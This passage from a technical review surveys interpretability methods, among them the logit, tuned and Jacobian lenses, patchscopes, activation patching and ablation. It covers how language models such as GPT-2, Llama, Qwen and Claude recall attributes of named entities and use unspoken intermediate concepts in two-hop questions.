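Gurnee and colleagues report that Hernandez and colleagues found in 2023 that such maps approximate the model well. For example, a map for "plays instrument" produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". Passing the map's output through the unembedding gives a ranked list of instruments. Researchers can use this "attribute lens" at any mention of Davis, even in a sentence unrelated to instruments.

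The constant $b_r$ can cause false positives. If most of the example musicians were guitarists, the map may return "guitar" for a chemist. Applying the map to people who play no instrument shows how much the constant contributes. Because the researcher supplies the relation, the map shows only that "trumpet" can be decoded, not that it is prominent. The method also works only when the relation is close to linear.

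### Descriptions from the model and sparse features

Patchscopes use the model itself to describe a vector in words. The researcher copies the vector at "Merkel" from one layer of the original run. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "Paris: capital of France. Mozart: Austrian composer. x:", and replaces the vector at "x" with the copied one. If the model continues with "German politician", the copied vector caused that description. Unlike a lens, the method can produce phrases and whole descriptions.

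However, the model may recall the fact during the second run. If the copied vector identifies only the name "Merkel", the layers after the insertion can still look up who she is, as they would in an ordinary prompt. The description may then include facts that the vector didn't contain. Inserting the vector near the end of the network leaves fewer layers for this lookup, although a vector from an early layer may not make sense there. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that methods that produce free text risk making up content that isn't in the activations.

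A sparse autoencoder takes the opposite approach and divides the vector into parts. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and tries to rebuild each activation from a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Researchers usually name a direction after the texts that activate it most. This method can reveal concepts that have no one-word name, but it takes a lot of compute to train and the names may be wrong. A direction labelled "ocean" might activate on anything wet or blue, in which case its activation on "shark" would be weak evidence that the model had recalled where sharks live.

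### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It corrects for the changes between layers without training a predictor. To build it, they ran the model on ordinary texts and calculated how a tiny change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at the same position and every later one. They then averaged these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

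$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

In the example with two numbers, later layers turned (0, 1) into (1, 0). The matrix $J_5$ would make the same swap, so "ocean" would now score 1 and "tax" would score 0. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula is the logit lens again. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a token's score as the dot product of $h_\ell$ with the token's J-lens vector (after a fixed adjustment for the final normalisation), divided by a positive number that is the same for every token and so doesn't affect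 the ranking.

Averaging the Jacobian over many unrelated texts separates a concept from its effects in any one prompt. In a quiz with the instruction "answer B if the country is France", a stronger "France" in the activations makes "B" more likely. In a question about capitals, it makes "Paris" more likely. A Jacobian from either prompt alone would mix these effects with the meaning of the vector. In the average, the prompt-specific effects should mostly cancel, leaving the model's general tendency to say "France" at some point.

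Later positions also matter, especially for facts about an entity. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear later in the text. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, versions of the J-lens that consider only the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's quantitative tests. The review attributes the rest of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens to later tokens.

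A Jacobian might work better than a trained map for detecting unmentioned attributes. A regression from middle layers to the final one learns what usually accompanies a thought about basketball, including ideas the model hasn't computed yet. A Jacobian measures how the final layer would change if that thought became very slightly stronger, which leaves little room for new associations. This matters for measuring recall because a lens that adds its own associations would show them even when the model hasn't recalled them.

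The mathematics makes the difference less clear-cut. Suppose the final vector $f$ depended only on $h$, and $h$ followed a multivariate normal distribution. A result known as Stein's lemma would then give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f, h)\, \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary linear regression, so the two methods would produce the same matrix. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a relation of this type to connect the J-lens with the best linear readout, and examines how nonlinear layers and non-normal activations make them differ. Whether the J-lens is immune to learned associations therefore depends on how real activations are distributed, and its definition alone doesn't guarantee that immunity.

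Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can reconstruct with only positive weights. The number of vectors must be limited because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so an unlimited combination could reconstruct almost anything. In the layers they measured, the J-space accounted for at most about 10% of the variance in the activations, after they subtracted what random directions could explain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) instead uses "J-space" for the range of layers where the lens works best.

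### Which layers and concepts the J-lens covers

In Sonnet 4.5, that range runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, and several measurements change near its edges. Before 38%, the scores look close to random, and no small group of tokens stands out. Within the range, the same token often ranks first at neighbouring positions, as one would expect if it represented a topic. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next word of the output.

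These measurements all use the lens, so they might describe the lens rather than the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test without it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ...", they replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the depth, they switched sharply from one country to the other. The model's processing does seem to change at that depth, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no recalled attributes.

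This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to know when recall begins. GPT-type models rely heavily on early MLP sublayers for stored facts, so the J-lens may be least readable where much of the recall takes place. Other studies don't always measure the band for each new model. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) applied the same percentages to Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, which gave layers 24 to 57 of 62.

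The lens can also show only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The concepts it can show therefore depend on the model's vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen models have many Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and in Qwen 3.6 27B the outside review found single tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. The reviewers suspect that English-language models have similar concepts that a single-token lens can't show.

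A list of tokens doesn't show how the tokens are related. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear in one readout, that doesn't show that the model has connected the number with the legs. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or content that they failed to recognize.

### How well the J-lens performs

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a concept that was in neither the text nor the answer, such as "Mars" as an intermediate step to the answer "red". They counted the concept as found if it reached the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and repeated this for different values of $k$. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was substantial for translation, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors, but modest for two-hop questions and associations. The tuned lens did worst.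 On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and mostly missed "Mars".

Taking each word's best rank across all layers gives even unrelated words many chances to appear, so comparing against them is useful here too. The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because a lens that predicts the answer well may hide the steps before it.

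Results on open models are more mixed:

- The outside review built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts. The translation and typing-error results held up, while poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. The association scores were low, but the test accepted only one correct word per prompt, and the reviewer found that related words ranked well on inspection.
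- On the spider prompt in Gemma-3-4b-pt, *J-Space* found "spiders" from layer 21, about five layers earlier than with the logit lens. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a public tool, also shows "spiders" at the top for a Qwen model. Both are single examples.
- *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B for words that are present inside the model but suppressed in its answer. Between 61% and 94% of the depth, the J-lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. The two disagreed on four prompts, all in the J-lens's favour. If each lens were equally likely to win a disagreement, a result this one-sided would happen $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 12.5\%$ of the time, so it could easily be chance.
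- In GPT-2 small and medium, the failed replication found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token in nearly every layer. This agrees with Anthropic's own finding. More surprisingly, it also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead. The author, a self-described beginner, used at most 150 texts and didn't test for unspoken concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

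*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used systems whose hidden states are known in advance, so there was no need to guess what the lens should find. The lens found directions associated with those states without being given the states themselves. This supports the basic idea, but a language model's knowledge of Merkel is much messier than a handful of known states.

The evidence that the J-lens improves on the logit lens is therefore strongest for Claude models, the models Anthropic tested it on. According to the outside review, the J-lens is useful for suggesting hypotheses but likely to produce many false positives. A single readout with "ocean" near the top is a reason to investigate further.

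### Patching, swapping and ablation

None of these readouts shows that later layers use what the vector contains. Activation patching tests this by changing the vector and observing the output. A researcher runs "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" and saves the vector at "Merkel" from one layer. They then run the same sentence about Emmanuel Macron, replace the vector at "Macron" in that layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. Repeating this at each layer shows at which layers the name's vector affects the answer.

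To measure the effect, let $D$ be the log-probability of "German" minus that of "French". Suppose $D$ is 4 in the Merkel run, −5 in the Macron run and 2.5 after the patch. The patch has restored this share of the difference:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Macron}}}{D_{\text{Merkel}} - D_{\text{Macron}}} = \frac{2.5 + 5}{4 + 5} \approx 83\%$$

The vector at "Merkel" therefore carries information that can produce "German". But the patch replaced the whole vector, so that information may have been her identity, her language or her country. To test "Germany" alone, the researcher has to leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

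Gurnee and colleagues do this with a coordinate swap. They put the J-lens vectors for the two concepts side by side in a matrix $V$, and calculate how much of each the activation contains:

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds the coordinates even when the two vectors overlap, and $\sigma$ now stands for exchanging the two entries of $c$. Suppose "Germany" is (1, 0, 0), "France" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (5.6, 0.8, 7). The activation contains 5 units of "Germany" and 1 of "France", and its third number, 7, belongs to neither. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "Germany" and 5 of "France", which makes it (4, 4, 7), with the third number unchanged.

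An ablation removes something instead of exchanging it. A researcher can subtract the activation's component along one direction, or disable a whole part of the network. To stop information from flowing between two positions, Geva and colleagues set the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which made the attention weight zero. They did this in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could still pass through the next.

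This kind of redundancy causes false negatives. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly, and found that a later loop could rebuild a direction the researchers had deleted. The effect was weaker in Qwen, the comparison model, where 72% of correct answers stayed correct after the researchers removed the direction for the prompt's main concept, 64% after they removed ten directions, and 97% after a control removal. If an answer stays correct after an ablation, the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to compute it.

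Editing an activation to test whether a model uses a concept can produce false positives. The edited activation may be unlike any that occurred in training, and the answer may then change because the edit disrupted the computation, even if the model never used the concept. A random change of the same size is a useful control. It's also better to predict the new answer in advance. If replacing "Germany" with "France" turns "German" into "French", general disruption is an unlikely explanation, but it remains likely if the answer merely stops being "German".

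The direction may also be inaccurate. The outside review points out that removing an imperfect J-lens vector removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. Still, when Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions from all three lenses on two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating the others.

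If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping the country's vector can also produce the predicted capital even when the model doesn't use the country to find the answer. Researchers can check for this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each swap works. If the model uses the intermediate concept, swapping it should work at earlier layers than swapping the answer. In the Qwen replication, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the two-hop results don't establish that Qwen used that concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy.

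The table uses the grades of evidence from the first section and gives the highest grade each method can normally support.

| Method | Grade of evidence | Main false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Prominent | Common tokens, and words whose vectors resemble the cue's |
| Tuned lens | Prominent | The likely answer, predicted before the model has computed it |
| Attributes rate | Prominent, over many tokens | General vocabulary that would match any entity |
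| Probe | Decodable | Memorised names, or hints in their spelling |
| Linear relation map | Decodable | The usual answer for that relation, whoever the entity is |
| Patchscopes | Decodable | Facts the model looks up after the vector is inserted |
| Sparse autoencoder | Prominent | A feature whose label doesn't match what activates it |
| Jacobian lens | Prominent | Noise and neighbouring words that look meaningful afterwards |
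| Activation patching | Causal, for the whole vector | Crediting one attribute with the effect of another |
| Coordinate swap | Causal, for one concept | Overlap between the inserted concept and the answer |
| Ablation | Causal | General disruption of the computation |

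## How does naming an entity bring up its attributes?

Geva and colleagues list the logit-lens tokens for the name of the ice hockey player Mark Messier at several depths. At layer 25 of 48 in GPT-2, the top tokens at the end of his name included "Jr", "Sr", "era" and "Clarence". Some of these could simply be the next word after a man's name. By layer 35, the top tokens had changed to "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers". Messier played for all three of those teams, but the list also contained "Islanders" and "Leafs", two teams he never played for. The tokens changed similarly in GPT-J between layers 13 and 17 of 28.

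Such lists still include guesses about the next word. At layer 40, the list for "Iron Man" begins with "3" and "2", presumably because of the sequels, and words like "Marvel" and "comics" come after them.

### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues explain these lists as the first of three steps. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple", they propose this sequence:

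1. Early MLP sublayers add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. This is enrichment.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the final position uses the relation to extract "Apple" from the enriched vector.

They tested this on CounterFact, a collection of prompts that each give an entity and a relation and have a known answer. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, so the account describes successful recall.

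The main evidence for enrichment is the attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. At the last token of the name, this rate rose to nearly 50% in the middle and upper layers, well above the rate at other positions. Chance can't explain a rate that high, because each entity's Wikipedia tokens made up only about 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary. General vocabulary could explain part of it, though, since the study had no comparison with an unrelated entity's tokens.

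The words were mostly absent from the name's input vectors. When Geva and colleagues averaged the vectors of a name's tokens, the rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Using only the best token in each name raised the average rate to 19.3% and 28.6%, respectively. To find out what adds the other words, they set the outputs of ten consecutive sublayers at the name to zero and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLP sublayers lowered it by about 88%, while removing attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%. Removing ten sublayers is a crude test because it could disrupt the model generally, but the milder effect of removing attention suggests that the drop isn't just due to such disruption.

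The early MLPs might store the facts, or they might convert information already in the vector into a form that the logit lens can decode. Geva and colleagues doubt that better decoding explains the whole rise, since the rate is low for input vectors and still increases in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate. They also split the MLP outputs into smaller contributions. For Leonard Bernstein, one of the largest contributions in layer 4 promoted "violin", "opera", "composer" and "piano". They found such cases by inspection and didn't measure how common they are.

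For the second step, the researchers stopped the final position from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to factual recall, because GPT-type models depend heavily on attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When the researchers left the first token available, blocking the name reduced the probability by up to 40%, and the order of the two steps stayed the same.

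Each attention sublayer consists of several heads. A head computes its own attention weights and applies its own matrix to what it takes from each position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts and 76.7% of the GPT-J prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention sublayer at the final position. For MLP sublayers, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the name, the attention figure for GPT-2 fell from 68.2% to 30.2%.

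Enrichment may not always supply the answer, because attention heads can also store links between names and attributes in their weights. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had weights that linked a token of the name directly to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 links "iPod" to "Apple". With a head like this, the vector at "iPod Classic" may only have to identify the product, and the head can supply the company. Enrichment still seems to help, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the upper attention sublayers received entity vectors from early layers in place of the current ones.

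### Several partial answers that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective form of extraction. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the residual stream being a sum. The score of a word $w$ at the end of the network is therefore roughly a sum too:

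$$\text{score}(w) \approx \sum_c u_w \cdot o_c$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ (a head or an MLP sublayer) adds at the final position, and $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $w$. They also split each head's contribution into the part from the name and the part from the words of the relation.

For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components raise the scores of words related to the Colosseum and others raise the scores of countries in general. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

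| Word | From the Colosseum | From "country" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither source alone picks out "Italy", but their sum does. Chughtai and his co-authors call heads that draw mainly on the name "subject heads", those that draw mainly on the relation "relation heads", and those that draw on both "mixed heads". They estimate that subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP sublayers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score, and the factor of ten that separates the types of head is somewhat arbitrary.

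The subject heads are the most relevant to associative recall, because they often extract an attribute whether or not it is relevant to the prompt. For example, a subject head raises the score of "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire". Applying individual heads directly to the enriched vectors shows how loose the associations can be. A head that extracts countries gives "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, evidently because of his surname. Another gives "Swedish" and "Sweden" as well as "Danish" for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. A head that extracts sports gives "fight" for the Colosseum.

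In both studies, early layers enrich the entity's representation, but the accounts differ on how the model then selects an attribute. Geva and colleagues describe the relation as a query that selects one attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the name changed with the relation in an interpretable way, and all of these dealt with countries. In their account, the model selects the attribute mostly by adding up the contributions.

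This may be less true of larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation words, "plays the sport of". When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the name, the head no longer favoured the right sport. The model had apparently copied information about the player onto those words. Information about the question and the entity can therefore combine before it reaches the final position.

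### How many layers the answer needs

Removing ten sublayers at once can't show which layers a particular fact requires. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the entity's vector. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly.

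The researchers' first procedure, *lock*, freezes the vector at the entity's name. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they take the vector at "Merkel" after a given layer and use it to replace the vectors at that position in all later layers. The rest of the prompt is processed as usual, so later tokens can still attend to the frozen vector. The sufficient layer is the earliest layer at which they can freeze the vector and the model still answers "German". It averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, although some prompts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

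The second procedure, *isolate*, tests which of the earlier layers matter. The researchers also run the prompt with another entity, for example "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They send Merkel's vector through only a chosen set of layers. In the skipped layers between these, the vector at the name comes from the Gates run, so those layers can't pass on anything about Merkel.

In the study's illustration, layer 9 is the sufficient layer. When Merkel's input vector jumps to layer 5, the model outputs "English", so this skips something necessary. A jump to layer 4 still gives "German". From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8, and the search continues until the vector is sufficient. The resulting layers form an attribute-computation path, and none of them can be removed without losing the answer.

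The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the input vector as one, so several layers contribute to most facts. Paths skipped at least one layer before the sufficient one in 33.1% of Llama's cases and 78.6% of Qwen's, so "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen's paths much better than Llama's.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue beyond the sufficient layer. They found a different path that also produced the answer in 80.1% of Llama's cases and 82.7% of Qwen's. These alternative paths were longer, ending on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. In about a third of prompts, the beginning of the original path could be combined with the end of the alternative one.

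This shows that the models can produce the answer in more than one way when researchers force them to. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the models use these alternatives in ordinary runs. The layer where the alternative paths end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received Merkel's latest vector instead of one from the Gates run, the alternative paths ended at layers 17.73 and 20.87, while the original paths hardly changed.

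The researchers ran two further tests on the vector from the sufficient layer. In one, they built it along the original path and then replaced it with Gates's vectors in all later layers. The model failed in more than 99% of cases, so the later layers still needed information from the name. In the other, they gave this vector to the later layers but used Gates's vectors in all the earlier ones. Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%, so the vector is often not enough without the earlier steps, perhaps because other positions had already taken information from them. Gates's vectors may also have caused some failures by sending conflicting information to the rest of the prompt.

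### Attention or MLPs?

Hochman and colleagues treated each layer as a unit, so their results don't show whether its attention or its MLP is responsible for recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compared the two in 17 models, using 100 correctly answered prompts for each. It found that Qwen models rely more on early attention, but this result depends on the test used.

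In the first test, the researchers added noise to the input vectors of the name, which lowered the probability of the answer. They then restored the output of one attention or MLP sublayer to the value it had without noise. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP sublayers at the last token of the name recovered the most probability. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from Qwen, early attention sublayers were also important.

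The second test started from a restored vector and corrupted one sublayer again, choosing the layers where the first test had found the most concentrated effects. The recovered probability fell by these amounts:

| Model | After corrupting an MLP | After corrupting attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

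Here the MLP matters more in every model, including the two based on Qwen. The researchers argue that corrupting one attention sublayer has little effect because attention can send the same information along other routes. They therefore rely more on a third test, in which they set five consecutive sublayers to zero at the name and counted related words, including near-synonyms, among the top 50 tokens. In this test, removing early attention greatly reduced this count in Qwen.

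Even this doesn't prove that Qwen's attention stores the facts, because attention also assembles a name from its tokens. Without it, the vector at the last token of "Pietro Mennea" would contain little more than "nea", and the MLPs would have almost nothing to identify him by. The number of related words would then fall even if the MLPs stored all the facts. The researchers suggest that differences in how models split names into tokens may contribute, but leave the cause open.

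The division between model families also has exceptions. In the third test, Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention, like Qwen, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. In the first test, attention contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large. There is good evidence that early layers matter in all these families, but the claim that Qwen stores its facts in attention is still an interpretation.

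### Attributes as parts of the entity's vector

The accounts so far treat facts as something that a model looks up in the weights of its layers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that the entity's vector can hold the facts, leaving the MLP to select the right one. If a model knows $R$ relations, the vector for entity $s$ is a sum of $R$ parts:

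$$x_s = \sum_{r=1}^{R} B_r \, a_r(s)$$

Here $a_r(s)$ is a code for the entity's attribute under relation $r$, and the matrix $B_r$ puts that code in its own part of the vector. Merkel's vector would include a part for "German", another for "Hamburg", where she was born, and so on.

In a simplified version of the selector, every code consists of zeros and ones. When the prompt is about the mother tongue, the MLP leaves the language part unchanged and subtracts 1 from every number in the other parts. It then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $1 - 1 = 0$ and $0 - 1$ becomes 0, only the code for "German" remains. The same MLP would work for any entity, because it contains no facts about Merkel.

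Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a vector with $6R\log N + 1$ dimensions is enough for $N$ entities, so each doubling of $N$ adds the same number of dimensions. They also trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 entities. With 16 relations, a model that could learn its input vectors needed 128 dimensions to memorise them all, while one with fixed random vectors needed 512.

During training, the MLP also became a selector, which picks out the requested fact from an entity's vector. The researchers froze a trained model's MLP, made up new random facts, and changed only the entity vectors to encode them. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so the MLP could not have been a table of the old facts.

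When models were too small, with 24 to 48 dimensions and 16 relations, 78% to 84% of their errors were attributes of the right entity under the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Such a model might give Merkel's birthplace when asked for her language. The vector also contains the entity's other attributes, and the selector fails to suppress them.

Unlike these small models, large language models have dozens of layers, and their facts follow patterns instead of being random. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked for the same structure in five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the attribute's output direction from the vector at the entity's last token, then tested it on entities left out of the training.

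The reported score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a correct attribute 1 point if it ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. For people, it was already 0.44 at the input, so the rise to 0.69 is better evidence of enrichment than the 0.69 itself.

The first set of facts came from Claude, so the researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each model, they kept only the facts it could recall. At the best layer, the correct attribute ranked first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common attribute. Several kinds of attribute can therefore be decoded from the vector at a name. The causal experiments cover only the small models, so they don't show that pretrained models use the same selection mechanism.

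### Usable early, readable late

Llama 3.1 8B appears in two of these studies with very different depths. Its entity vector is enough for the answer after about layer 5 of 32, but the linear probes on T-REx work best at about 75% of the depth, or layer 24. Other measurements also come out much later than the sufficient layer:

| What happens | Model | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen entity vector is enough for the answer (Hochman and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 4.61 of 32, on average |
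| The same | Qwen3 8B | Layer 7.97 of 36, on average |
| "Hockey" is among the top tokens for Messier (Geva and colleagues) | GPT-2 | Between layers 25 and 35 of 48 |
| Heads have weights that link names to answers (Geva and colleagues) | GPT-2 | Mostly layers 24 to 45 of 48 |
| The J-lens begins to give clear readouts (Gurnee and colleagues) | Sonnet 4.5 | About 38% of depth |
| Linear probes work best on T-REx (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B and two others | About 75% of depth |

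These results can all be true, because they measure different things. Freezing the vector at "Merkel" after layer 5 doesn't stop the rest of the network from working on it. A head at the final position can still take the frozen vector $h$ in layer 20 and multiply it by its own matrix $W$. The frozen vector may have no "German" in it that a lens can find, while the head's output does:

$$u_{\text{German}} \cdot h \approx 0, \qquad u_{\text{German}} \cdot (W h) > 0$$

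The logit lens measures how easily attributes can be read from the vector at the name, but the model's answer depends partly on whether the model can produce an attribute from that vector. In an ordinary run, the later layers at the name itself can convert the vector into a more readable form, which would explain why attributes become easier to read long after the vector is good enough to produce one.

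Hochman and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can use vectors that are hard to interpret. They applied Patchscopes, which makes the model describe a vector in words, to the entity vectors along each path. For names of several tokens, they recovered the full name somewhere along the original path in only 12.9% of Llama's cases and 9.1% of Qwen's, even though every path led to the right answer. Patchscopes can fail to recover a name that a vector does encode, so the low figures don't mean that the vectors lacked the entity's identity.

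The layer where a probe works best is different from the layer where information first appears. On T-REx, the probes had some success even at the input and improved in later layers. A vector can also lead the model to answer "German" without containing that fact. If the vector identifies Merkel clearly enough, heads or MLPs at other positions in the prompt may look up her language. The early result from Llama is therefore strong evidence about when the entity's own position holds enough information for the model to answer, but it doesn't show that the model had recalled "German" by layer 5.

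### Attributes the prompt doesn't ask for

Most of these experiments test the same attribute that the prompt asks for. If the vector at "Merkel" is sufficient for "German" when the question is about her mother tongue, we learn little about whether it also brings up "chemistry". The problem is worse in most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts, which put the relation before the name, so the vector at "Merkel" may become specialised for that question.

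The attributes rate is more informative because it counts words of every kind, such as "Marvel", "comics" and "armor" for Iron Man, which can't all be the answer to one question. But Geva and colleagues' prompts also include both word orders, and the rate doesn't distinguish true attributes from loose associations.

Chughtai and colleagues put the name first in all their prompts, so enrichment takes place before the model has processed the question. They also recorded how other attributes ranked at the end of the prompt. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "quarterback" ranked fifth among all possible next tokens. After the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, "Paris" ranked third. These attributes may have ranked high because they resemble the answers, "football" and "France". But after "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", "CBE", a British honour he held, ranked 31st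 and "cosmology" 47th, and neither resembles "Cambridge" much. In other cases, the unrequested attributes ranked much lower. After "England has the capital city of", the highest-ranked one in the researchers' set was "Queen Elizabeth", at 220th.

The ranks were not compared with those for unrelated entities, so some of these words might rank just as high after another British scientist's name. The subject heads give more specific evidence. When the question asked for Michael Jordan's country, the researchers traced part of the score for "basketball" to a head that attended to his name. An attribute the question did not ask for had changed the output probabilities, though not enough to become the answer.

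Prompts that begin with the name would also allow a stricter test of enrichment. The vector at "Merkel" is the same in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" and "Angela Merkel's birthplace is", because later words can't affect it. If freezing it after layer 5 changed neither answer, one early vector would be enough for both attributes, at least one of which wasn't needed to complete the prompt. Hochman and colleagues had only a few prompts in this order and found no strong effect of order. They tested each prompt for its own answer, not for the entity's other attributes.

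## Does the model use what it recalls but does not say?

The clearest evidence that a model uses unspoken knowledge comes from two-hop questions, whose answers depend on something that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires two facts. The animal that spins webs is the spider, and a spider has eight legs. The model only has to write "8". In general, the first fact leads from $e_1$ to an unnamed intermediate $e_2$, and the second leads from $e_2$ to the answer $e_3$:

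$$e_1 \xrightarrow{\;r_1\;} e_2 \xrightarrow{\;r_2\;} e_3$$

If the model reaches its answer through $e_2$, replacing $e_2$ inside the model should change the answer predictably. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the "spider" part of the activations for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs an ant has.

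Two-hop questions are a favourable case because the model needs the intermediate answer to work out the final one. They can show that a model can use something it hasn't said, but not that it uses every association that becomes active, such as "chancellor" when the question is about Merkel's mother tongue.

### Early evidence from open models

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using 45,595 prompts of 52 types on three sizes of Llama 2. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder.

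For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score for the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then checked whether this score was higher than in a prompt with a different song ("Thriller") or a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'").

For the second step, they compared the model's next-token distribution $p_2$ on the two-hop prompt with its distribution $p_1$ on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

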